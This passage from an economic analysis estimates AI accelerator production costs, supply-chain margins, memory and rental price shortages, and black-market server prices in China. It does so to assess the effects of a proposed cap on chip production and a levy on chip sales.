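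### Next year's growth and the parts already on order

Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%, although investors had wondered whether it would drop the forecast after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) attributes the increase to rising demand and more support from suppliers. In August, Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* put the revenue implied by 70% growth at close to $700 billion. If Nvidia meets its forecast for January, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion.

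Some of that growth comes from Nvidia raising its prices rather than selling more chips. When Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked in August how products and pricing contributed to the forecast, Huang talked about demand and how much customers spend per data centre but gave no figure for price. A cap that froze production at this year's level would therefore prevent an increase of less than 75% in the number of chips.

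Nvidia's operating profit for fiscal 2027 should be about $277 billion. Under the forecast, if gross margin is 72.5% next year and operating expenses grow by half, as they are doing this year, operating profit would be about $480 billion. Compensating Nvidia for the profits it expects rather than the profits it has now would therefore cost about $200 billion more a year, which exceeds TSMC's annual revenue at its current pace.

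Nvidia has already promised to buy many of the parts. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and Scott attributes most of the latest increase to multi-year memory contracts. About $203 billion of the total falls in fiscal 2028, up from $87 billion in the July schedule. With revenue of $740 billion and a gross margin of 72–73%, Nvidia would spend $200–207 billion on production that year, so it has ordered about as much as it would need. However, some of these parts will go into systems it sells later. Kerravala reports from the November call that the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade.

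A cap that halved output in fiscal 2028 would leave Nvidia with contracts for about twice the parts it could use. Either Nvidia would pay for parts it could not sell, or its suppliers would release it from the contracts and lose the orders, and both would have a claim for compensation. A small precedent came in spring 2025, when the American government began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations, and its gross margin for the quarter fell to 60.5%.

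Memory makers could limit their losses by moving wafer capacity from HBM back to ordinary memory. Scott points out that HBM uses the same wafer capacity as the memory in phones and computers. The move would lower the price of ordinary memory and leave the equipment that stacks HBM chips mostly unused.

### What the accounts leave out

Nvidia divides data-centre revenue by type of customer, not by product, so the $288 billion in the table includes profit on networking equipment, central processors and software. These are a growing part of its sales. On the August call, Nvidia estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity brought it $18 billion with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The larger sum includes central processors, networking and chips developed with Groq, a company that specialises in fast responses from AI models. Nvidia's written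 commentary from August also describes a campus in Ohio where each generation of equipment could include 1.5 million accelerators and bring in $150–200 billion. That is $100,000–133,000 per accelerator, including the equipment around it.

This makes a levy on accelerators alone easy to avoid. Nvidia could charge less for the accelerator and more for the networking equipment and software that customers buy with it. It has also begun to guarantee some smaller cloud operators part of their income in return for a share of their rental revenue above a minimum. Kress said "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. A levy on hardware sales would give Nvidia a reason to take more of its payment from the rent.

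Accounts also don't separate rent from the return that investors need. Accountants subtract the cost of a factory over several years, so TSMC's current profit does not yet reflect most of the $60–64 billion it plans to invest in 2026. It is building or planning 13 plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. Its annual return on shareholders' equity is 45.5%. If shareholders would accept 12%, TSMC could lose about three quarters of its profit and still keep them. But 12% is a guess, and investors may insist on more for funding new plants before they know whether AI demand will last. A cap would make some planned plants unnecessary and free the money meant for them, but plants already under construction would lose value unless TSMC found other customers.

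The accounts of successful chip designers leave out what other companies spent on research that failed. Nvidia's operating expenses are only 8% of its revenue, but investors who finance a new chip designer also have to allow for the many that never sell a successful product.

It is hard to tell how long these margins will last. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 72.4% to 75.0% in the year to July 2026 while its revenue doubled, so it hasn't yet had to cut prices to grow. In August the company expected supply to remain short until at least January 2028, but rental prices for some of its chips fell sharply in November. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the customers Nvidia has invested in, are designing their own chips. Huang replied that such chips often serve a single cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's anywhere and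 for every stage of AI work.

Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will use. It expects about a quarter of next year's business to come from AI developers that need this kind of support. If those developers can't pay their bills, Nvidia's losses on its investments and guarantees will offset part of the profit it reports today. A public fund that had budgeted from the 2026 accounts would then have less money than it planned for.

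## What an accelerator costs to make

Company accounts can't show what a single accelerator costs to make, but a cost model can estimate it by adding up the costs of the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* does this for the B200, which Nvidia began to ship in late 2024.

### Adding up the parts of a B200

A B200 contains two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for the wafer they come from. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64 dies this large, but many are defective. In the model, between 40% and 70% of the dies work, with 60% as the most likely value. At 60%, Nvidia gets about 38 good dies per wafer, enough for 19 accelerators, so each pair of dies costs about $900.

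The dies share 192 gigabytes of HBM, which costs $14–17 per gigabyte in the model. At the most likely price of $15, the memory costs about $2,900, more than three times as much as the dies.

Nobody publishes the price of packaging one B200, so Epoch AI estimates it from TSMC's revenue. It takes the share from advanced packaging, assigns 70–85% of that to CoWoS, and assumes that Nvidia uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity. Nvidia's packages are larger and more complex than most, so its share of CoWoS revenue could be up to 1.3 times its share of capacity. Dividing Nvidia's portion of the revenue by 4.5–5 million Blackwell modules, with an allowance for a more expensive version of the chip, gives about $1,100 per B200.

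Some modules fail their tests after packaging, and the dies and memory inside them are lost. If 80% pass, Nvidia must buy 1.25 sets of these parts for every accelerator it sells, which raises their cost from $3,800 to $4,750. The model uses pass rates from 65% to 95% and estimates the loss at about $1,000 per good module, with a range of $420–1,700. The packaging charge already accounts for failures, because the model divides it by the number of good modules. The remaining $500 pays for the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

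Most of the inputs are ranges, so the total comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input, adds up the cost, and repeats this many times. The central result is about $6,400, and Epoch AI gives a range of $5,700 to $7,300. This is narrower than the range from adding up all the lowest values and then all the highest, because the parts are unlikely to all be cheap, or all be expensive, at the same time.

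Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 would sell for $30,000–40,000. If the chip costs $6,400 to make, Nvidia's margin is 79–84%. Including the full cost range widens this only to 76–86%. Better price data would improve the estimate more than better cost data.

The export controls on the H20 made it possible to check the method. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock, which its accounts valued at production cost. Epoch AI divided that sum by its own estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches independent reports of how many H20s the controls had stranded.

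### Why whole systems earn a lower margin

Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger products, such as racks of 72, which also contain central processors, cables and other parts. Its margin on these other parts is probably lower, partly because other companies can make many of them too. Suppose it charges $32,000 for the chip and $8,000 for other equipment that costs it $4,400. The margin is 80% on the chip, 45% on the rest and 73% overall, which is about the overall margin Epoch AI gave for Nvidia when it published the model. The $8,000 and $4,400 are invented, but the example shows that an 80% margin on chips is compatible with the lower overall margin in Nvidia's accounts.

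### What the industry spends on components

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for the main accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and multiplied them by the number of chips each company produced. The four companies used about $22 billion of components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. These sums cover only the accelerator modules, not the racks, networks or data centres around them.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
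|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Processor dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Boards, power delivery and other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Memory's share of the cost rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, because newer chips have far more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a B300, the B200's successor, has 288.

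Epoch AI gives two error ranges for each share. The narrower one varies the cost of memory between its 5th and 95th percentiles and keeps the other costs at their middle estimates, which puts memory's share in late 2025 at 60–67%. The wider one combines the highest plausible cost of memory with the lowest plausible costs of everything else, and then the reverse, which gives 54–73%. This is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary margin of error, since all four estimates would have to be badly wrong in ways that push memory's share in the same direction. In early 2024 the ranges were 48–56% and 42–62%. The rise is probably real because the narrow ranges for the two dates don't overlap, although the wide ones do.

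These figures suggest that the profits estimated from company accounts need correcting. That estimate assumed annual accelerator revenue of $52 billion for memory makers and $64 billion for TSMC, but in 2025 memory makers received about twice as much for accelerator parts as TSMC did. Dividing the same $116 billion in the 2025 proportions gives memory makers $78 billion and TSMC $38 billion. At the margins assumed earlier, memory makers' operating profit from accelerators rises from $34 billion to about $51 billion, and TSMC's falls from $37 billion to $22 billion. Their combined profit hardly changes, but memory makers would have a much larger claim to compensation than TSMC.

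A separate estimate also points to a lower figure for TSMC. TrendForce reports that analysts expect Nvidia to pay TSMC about $33 billion in 2026, or 22% of the foundry's revenue. Nvidia accounted for 77% of the four designers' component spending in late 2025. If it makes the same share of their payments to TSMC, the foundry will earn about $43 billion from accelerators in 2026.

### Taking the suppliers' profit out of the cost

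Much of the $2,900 that Nvidia pays for a B200's memory is profit for the memory makers, so calculating the whole supply chain's margin requires counting each part at what it costs its maker to produce.

That requires a guess at each supplier's gross margin. The 60% for memory is slightly below the operating margin assumed for 2026, because the price of $15 per gigabyte predates most of the recent rise in HBM prices. The 60% for dies is cautious, since TSMC's company-wide gross margin was 66.4% in its latest quarter. TSMC publishes no margin for packaging, so the 50% in the table is based on little evidence. Boards and the other small parts stay at full price.

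| Part of a B200 | Nvidia pays | Assumed supplier margin | Production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 60% | $1,160 |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 60% | $360 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 50% | $550 |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 | 60% | $400 |
| Board, power delivery, assembly, testing | $500 | not removed | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | | about $3,000 |

A chip that sells for $30,000–40,000 therefore costs the supply chain about $3,000 to make, a margin of 90–93%. Suppliers make about $600 of their profit on dies and memory that end up as scrap.

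The guesses about suppliers' margins have little effect on the chain's margin. If all three supplier margins were ten percentage points lower, the production cost would be about $3,600, and if they were ten points higher, it would be $2,400. The chain's margin stays between 88% and 94% because even the full $6,400 is small compared with the price.

The margin on a complete system is lower still. In the hypothetical $40,000 system, the chip would cost the supply chain $3,000 and the other equipment $4,400, leaving a margin of 82%, compared with the 85% estimated from company accounts. Some of the $4,400 is also profit for the equipment's makers, and counting it would probably bring the 82% closer to 85%.

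Production cost here includes a yearly charge for factories and machines. If a cap left some of them idle, TSMC and the memory makers would still bear that charge. Making one fewer chip would then save the supply chain less than $3,000, so the chain would lose slightly more than its margin on that chip.

### Higher prices and the Rubin generation

TSMC plans to raise base prices for advanced processes by 5–10% in 2027, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*. Customers who need extra capacity for high-performance chips would pay a premium on top, for a total increase of up to 25%. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers have begun to receive notices of higher prices from the first quarter, and that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance.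 TSMC may also raise CoWoS prices by as much as 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though the company has not confirmed this.

If Nvidia had to pay 25% more for dies and 20% more for packaging, a B200 would cost about $500 more to make. That is less than 2% of its price, so Nvidia's margin would not change much. Nor will it change much with the new Rubin accelerators, which will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $20,000 on that process, compared with $18,500 on the 4-nanometre process used for Blackwell.

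Memory makes a bigger difference. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* cites an unnamed analyst's cost estimate of $38,902 for the Rubin "Superchip", which joins two Rubin accelerators to one Vera central processor. That includes $24,297 for memory, which seems to leave out half of the HBM. The memory figure equals $19,355 for the processor's memory plus $4,943 for HBM, the article's figure for one accelerator. If $4,943 covered both accelerators, Nvidia would be paying less than $9 per gigabyte of HBM, well below the $15 for the previous generation. With the second accelerator's HBM included, the Superchip costs about $43,800.

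The parts other than memory cost $14,600. Even if the two accelerators accounted for all of that, each would cost only about $12,200 including memory, nearly twice as much as a B200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that Nvidia will charge large cloud operators $55,000 per Rubin accelerator, so the margin would be at least 78%, about the same as on a B200. But if the $14,600 covers only one accelerator, the cost could be as high as $19,500 and the margin as low as 64%.

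Morgan Stanley estimates that cloud operators pay $7.8 million for a rack with 72 Rubin accelerators. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* explains that this figure is the buyer's price, although the headline of the Tom's Hardware article presents it as the cost of building a rack. GF Securities puts the cost of the parts at about $2.1 million, according to TrendForce (2026). The difference is 73% of the rack's price, though Nvidia shares it with the companies that build servers and supply other parts. At Morgan Stanley's prices, the accelerators make up only about half of the rack's price.

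HBM prices could soon be much higher than those used in these models. In *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Zafar reports a forecast of $53 per gigabyte in 2027. The 288 gigabytes in a Rubin accelerator would then cost about $15,300 instead of $4,900. If Nvidia kept its price at $55,000, its margin would fall by 19 percentage points, but Bernstein expects it to pass the increase on to buyers. Either way, the supply chain's margin would stay near 90% or rise, because the memory would cost no more to produce.

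Price increases take time to reach buyers. Materials and unfinished products made up 78% of Nvidia's inventory in July 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying more for memory several quarters before its own price increases take effect.

Nvidia is also redesigning its products to use less memory. TrendForce's article describes plans for smaller memory modules beside the Vera processor. Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that the next version of Rubin will have stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* estimates $1.5 million of HBM per rack, but the redesign probably makes that figure out of date.

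### The margin per H100-equivalent

Because the cap limits computing capacity, the margin has to be calculated per H100-equivalent instead of per chip. Epoch AI converts chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The treaty draft uses 16-bit operations, but this rarely changes the conversion, because most chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

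| Chip | Cost to its seller | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | $3,480 | about $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | $6,400 | $30,000–40,000 | 2.3 | $13,000–17,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | about $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | not estimated | about $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |

The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, which keeps about 60% of it as gross margin, according to Epoch AI. Google pays about a third of what Nvidia's customers pay for the same capacity, so a percentage levy on chip sales would collect about a third as much from TPUs as from Nvidia chips of equal capacity.

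The supply chain earns about $32,000 on a B200 sold for $35,000, or $13,900 per H100-equivalent. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists Epoch AI's estimates of shipments in the last quarter of 2025: 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Duprey's *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (2026) gives Nvidia's figure as 2,957,362, but Epoch AI warns that its estimates are not precise and that most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

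Together the five companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the quarter. If the chain earned $13,900 on each, its margin was $63 billion for the quarter, or $251 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, so it is reasonable to assume the industry has grown 80% since the end of 2025. With that growth, the margin would now be about $450 billion a year, close to the $460 billion estimated from company accounts.

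Some of that closeness is luck. If TPUs and Trainium chips are counted at the prices Google and Amazon pay, the chain earns only about $4,200 per H100-equivalent on them and the total falls to about $370 billion. The accounts include Nvidia's networking equipment, which makes up 15–20% of its data-centre revenue. Without it, their total would be about $400 billion. The calculation also treats every Nvidia chip as a B200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 now provides most of the capacity Nvidia sells. It costs buyers perhaps 10–20% more than the B200.

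The two methods also share some data. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments by dividing its reported revenue by an estimated price. Multiplying those shipments by a price mostly gives the same revenue back, so only the production cost is independent evidence. Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell chips by October 2025 is a separate check on volume. Epoch AI's method gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. If Huang's number is right, Nvidia sold more chips at a lower average price than Epoch AI estimates, and the total margin is about the same.

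The margin per H100-equivalent will probably fall as Rubin replaces Blackwell. If a Rubin accelerator counts as about eight H100-equivalents, as its advertised speed suggests, the chain would earn roughly $49,000 per chip, or $6,200 per H100-equivalent. A levy of $10,000 per H100-equivalent would take less than three quarters of the chain's margin on a B200. On a Rubin, it would exceed the margin unless a cap had first driven up the price.

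## What happened to prices when chips and memory ran short

Shortages have raised the price of accelerators, though no cap ever has. Since 2025, memory makers have had more orders than they can fill, cloud operators have run out of chips to rent, and American export controls have officially kept the best accelerators out of China. Buyers got less than they wanted at the old price, as they would under a cap. But demand was also growing fast, and most buyers could expect more supply later.

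### Memory in 2025 and 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 the contract price of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, was about five times its level a year earlier. LPDDR5, the low-power memory used in phones, cost about four times what it had a year earlier. Memory makers could not expand quickly, because a new plant takes years to build. The HBM in AI accelerators competes for the same wafers, so demand for accelerators caused part of the shortage.

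The makers kept most of the extra money. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won ($79 billion), up 328% from a year earlier, and its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, up 632%. These figures imply that revenue a year earlier was 24.4 trillion won (104.6 / 4.28) and operating profit was 11.4 trillion won (83.3 / 7.32), so the operating margin rose from 47% to 80%.

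The same figures give a rough idea of the average price increase. SK hynix's costs rose 63%, from about 13 trillion won to 21 trillion. If its output grew as much as its costs, its average price per unit was about 2.6 times that of a year before. The true figure could be higher or lower. Much of a memory plant's cost is fixed, so output may have grown faster than costs, and the company has also moved to more expensive products such as HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

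Ordinary memory probably accounts for most of the gain. Buyers usually agree on HBM prices about a year ahead, so those prices react slowly. The cost estimates for Nvidia's accelerators put HBM at about $15 per gigabyte for the B200 and $17 for Rubin, a 14% increase, while DDR5 prices quintupled. HBM would close much of that gap if its price reached the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein forecasts for 2027.

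HBM also seems to be a small part of SK hynix's sales. The component estimates imply that all three memory makers together receive about $78 billion a year for the memory in accelerators, which is roughly SK hynix's total revenue for three months. Even if SK hynix supplied all of that memory, it would account for only about a quarter of the company's annual revenue.

Memory makers could therefore ask for much more compensation than their HBM profits alone would justify. A cap would free wafers from HBM to make ordinary memory, which would lower its price. A 20% fall would cost SK hynix about $47 billion a year at its current sales, nearly as much as the estimated $51 billion that all three makers earn from accelerators. Samsung and Micron sell the same products, so they would lose money too. But buyers of phones and PCs would pay less, which would give governments a good reason to refuse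 these claims.

Buyers tolerate a large rise in the price of a component if it is a small part of what they are paying for, so a fivefold increase for memory doesn't mean that accelerators could go up fivefold too. Suppose a Rubin accelerator sells for $55,000 and contains $4,900 of HBM, and the price elasticity of demand for accelerators is 1.33. If Nvidia could get only 80% of the HBM it wanted, and each accelerator still needed the same amount, it would have to sell 20% fewer accelerators. Demand would fall that much if the accelerator's price rose by 18%, or about $10,000. If Nvidia passed on its costs dollar for dollar, the price of the HBM could triple before demand for accelerators fell by 20%.

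Accelerators make up a much larger share of the cost of a data centre. Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, and Nvidia estimates that $40 billion of the cost of a Vera Rubin data centre goes to Nvidia. If Nvidia's prices rose fivefold, the data centre would cost more than four times as much, and many companies would not build it.

The memory shortage also differs from a cap because makers are still free to expand. SK hynix plans to bring its new M15X plant to full capacity by the end of the year, but it still expects the shortage to last through 2030. Long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*, sees the industry's usual cycle of boom and bust giving way,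 for now, to steadier contracts. If that lasts, the memory market will more closely resemble a capped market, except that suppliers will keep the money. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026.

### Rents for accelerators

Many AI companies rent accelerators by the hour from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) or neoclouds (smaller specialists such as CoreWeave). SemiAnalysis's index of H100 rental prices on one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By March, customers could hardly find H100s, H200s or B200s to rent for any length of time. Other customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

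AI developers renewed their contracts for older chips, so those chips never came back onto the market. The memory shortage also made the chip shortage worse. Server assemblers raised prices by more than their memory costs had risen, and some cloud operators postponed or abandoned new data centres as a result.

Even after this rise, an H100 was cheaper to rent than when it was new. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.70–3.40 for one-year contracts in the first half of 2023. The midpoint, $3.05, is 30% above the March 2026 price. Between those dates, demand for computing power grew enormously, but the supply of chips, including much better ones, grew too.

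Short-term rents for newer chips rose faster. The investor Tunguz (2026) cites an index from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, that shows the rent for a B200 rising from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that it had reached $6.75 by 7 September, nearly three times the March figure. H100 rents on the same platform had risen 22% in a month, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting older ones.

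Then rents began to fall. In the United States, the B300 dropped from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic returned some of the chips it had been renting. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, in The Information, cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out their servers.

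| What the price covers | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, composite of many rental prices | $2.84 (October 2025) | $2.80 (March 2026) | −1% |
| H100, trading platform | $2.69 (August 2026) | $3.28 (7 September 2026) | +22% |
| B200, trading platform | $2.31 (March 2026) | $6.75 (7 September 2026) | +192% |
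| B300, US rent | $7.72 (October 2026) | $7.19 (late November 2026) | −7% |
| Blackwell chips from SpaceX | $15.50 (before the cut) | about $11 (November 2026) | −29% |

### Why rental indices disagree

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% in SemiAnalysis's index, while the firm's composite index, which measures something different, stayed almost flat. For the one-year index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud operators, buyers and sellers every month and takes the middle half of the prices they report. It checks the results against actual deals, including a few it arranged itself.

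The composite combines the survey data with hourly prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, and gives hyperscalers more weight. Cloud operators rarely change their posted prices for immediate rental, so when demand grows, they run out of chips before they raise prices. By February 2026, immediate rental of H100s had sold out, but a posted price still counted toward the composite even if nobody could get a chip for it. The composite also rejects implausibly large jumps and temporarily fills gaps with the last accepted price, which protects it from errors but could delay its response to a real surge.

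Advertised prices can also be higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, or 29% more. Comparing an earlier transaction price with a later advertised price would therefore show a large increase even if neither measure had changed.

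Short-term rents move before contract prices, by about 90 days in Tunguz's estimate. In late April, Tunguz expected the B200 to settle above $5.00 for the summer, and the September figure was well above that. One-year contracts are a better guide to a cap's effect, because more of the market rents this way and customers have to consider what a chip will be worth to them over a longer period. But they are little help in predicting the effect in a cap's fourth or fifth year.

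### Who gains when rents rise

Companies that already owned chips and could soon sign new contracts benefited most clearly. The one-year index rose by $0.65 an hour, which comes to $5,700 a year for an H100 in constant use. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone. If all of that capacity earned an extra $0.65 an hour per H100-equivalent, its owners would take in $26 billion more a year.

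Contract length determines who gets this money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compares what cloud operators earn per megawatt of data-centre capacity:

| Type of contract | Income per megawatt, per year |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million (HSBC's estimate) |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million |
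| Nvidia's contract with IREN, five years | $18.2–18.7 million |
| Nscale's average, five years or more | $13.5 million |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million |

Building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6–11.4 million a year spread over five years, so the Microsoft contract barely covers construction, while a short contract pays for it about four times over. The deals involve different chips and dates, and operators with short contracts risk having no tenant when they end, but scarcity probably explains much of the gap. If an operator signed a long contract before the shortage, its tenant benefited from the higher prices instead. SemiAnalysis had heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and renting them out.

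At the rent reported for late November, a server with eight B300s in constant use would bring in about $504,000 a year. Its factory price is around $550,000. Electricity, buildings and idle time would take a good part of the rent, but a buyer could still recover the cost quickly if rents held. Either Nvidia was charging much less than its customers would pay, or the customers expected rents to fall soon.

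A levy on new chips would collect none of the gain on installed chips, which could be larger than the premium on new ones. Suppose installed chips equal two years of current production and have four years of use left, while new chips last six. A cap halves production, and demand has an elasticity of 1.33 but doesn't grow. If rents rose immediately and then stayed level, owners of installed chips would gain $2.67 for every dollar of premium on the first year's new chips. Rents would actually rise gradually, which would benefit newer chips more, but owners of installed chips would still gain about $1.60 for every dollar.

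Rents would rise gradually because they depend on all the chips in use, while a cap limits only new ones. In the example, total capacity after one year is 2.5 years' worth of production instead of 3, so rents are 15% higher than without a cap. After four years they are 36% higher. Rents reach the full 68% increase given by the formula for chip prices only when today's chips have worn out and capacity is down by half.

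A company that buys a new chip in the first year would therefore collect about 38% more rent over the chip's six years of use. It wouldn't pay 68% more for the chip unless running costs were a large part of the rent, so the formula may overstate the early revenue from a cap. Growth in demand, however, would push early revenue up. If chip production would otherwise have grown by 75% a year, a fixed limit would leave the world short of capacity much sooner than in this example.

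Companies would also keep old chips running longer. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can keep older Nvidia chips worth renting, although cloud operators usually expect each new generation to make the previous one obsolete. Under a cap, a data centre that would have scrapped its H100s after five years might keep them for eight. This would ease the shortage and reduce the premium on new chips. It would also give even more of the gain to owners who had never paid the levy.

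### China under export controls

China had the largest price increase. American rules forbid the export of B300 servers to China, but traders buy them legally elsewhere and smuggle them in. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, gives a factory price of about $550,000 and tracks the asking price in Shenzhen from April to October 2026. TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) cites a June *Financial Times* report that the price had more than doubled within six months, from 4 million yuan.

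*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a later price of $2.8 million in early November, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million later that month. 方 cites the *South China Morning Post* for a price of $3 million in early December. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

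| Date | Asking price | Multiple of the $550,000 factory price |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | over 2.2 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | over 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | over 4.6 |
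| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | up to 6.2 |
| Early December 2026 | $3.0 million | 5.5 |

At $3 million, the markup over the factory price is about 445%, or $2.45 million per server. That money goes to smugglers, middlemen and whoever already owns a server in China. Nvidia earns none of it, because it sold the server at its normal price to a buyer elsewhere. The American government earns none of it either, although it collects payments on some licensed sales to China.

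It is hard to say how much of the markup comes from scarcity. If smugglers could bring in any number of servers at a fixed cost per server, competition would keep the price near the factory price plus that cost, including the risk of arrest and seizure, and the markup would reflect the difficulty of smuggling. If only a few servers could get through, however much smugglers spent, buyers would bid against each other and the markup would reflect scarcity. In late 2025 the markup was only about 10%, so smuggling must have been cheap and fairly easy. It has since become harder, which raises the cost of bringing in each server and reduces the number that arrive.

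Under a legal cap, a cloud operator with a permit would face no risk of prosecution and could get repairs from Nvidia, so it might pay more for a chip than a Chinese company pays for a smuggled one. The public fund could also collect money that smugglers now spend on evading customs. But a cap that left many more chips on the market would not push the price nearly as high.

Asking prices are also unreliable in a market with so much fraud. 财经杂志 follows a trader, Zhou Zijie, who spent two months trying to broker a sale in Shenzhen without completing one. Dozens of people gathered outside a hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposed to be staying, and everyone Zhou asked was a middleman. One seller would sell a single server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. Zhou expected a fee of about $5,000 per server, a tiny part of the price, but several middlemen may take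 a share of the same sale.

Reports of supply also conflict. Traders told the *South China Morning Post* that B300s had sold out, and that buyers were settling for H200s, H100s and even the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s going up for sale after a US rule of 16 November stopped Chinese companies from using chips in data centres abroad. Some may be in servers outside China that had lost their Chinese tenants, and other listings may be for servers that don't exist.

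Buyers have looked for substitutes. After a crackdown on smuggling in June, the price of A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*), and some buyers turned to gaming chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. A global cap would also limit Chinese accelerators, so buyers could not avoid it by switching to them.

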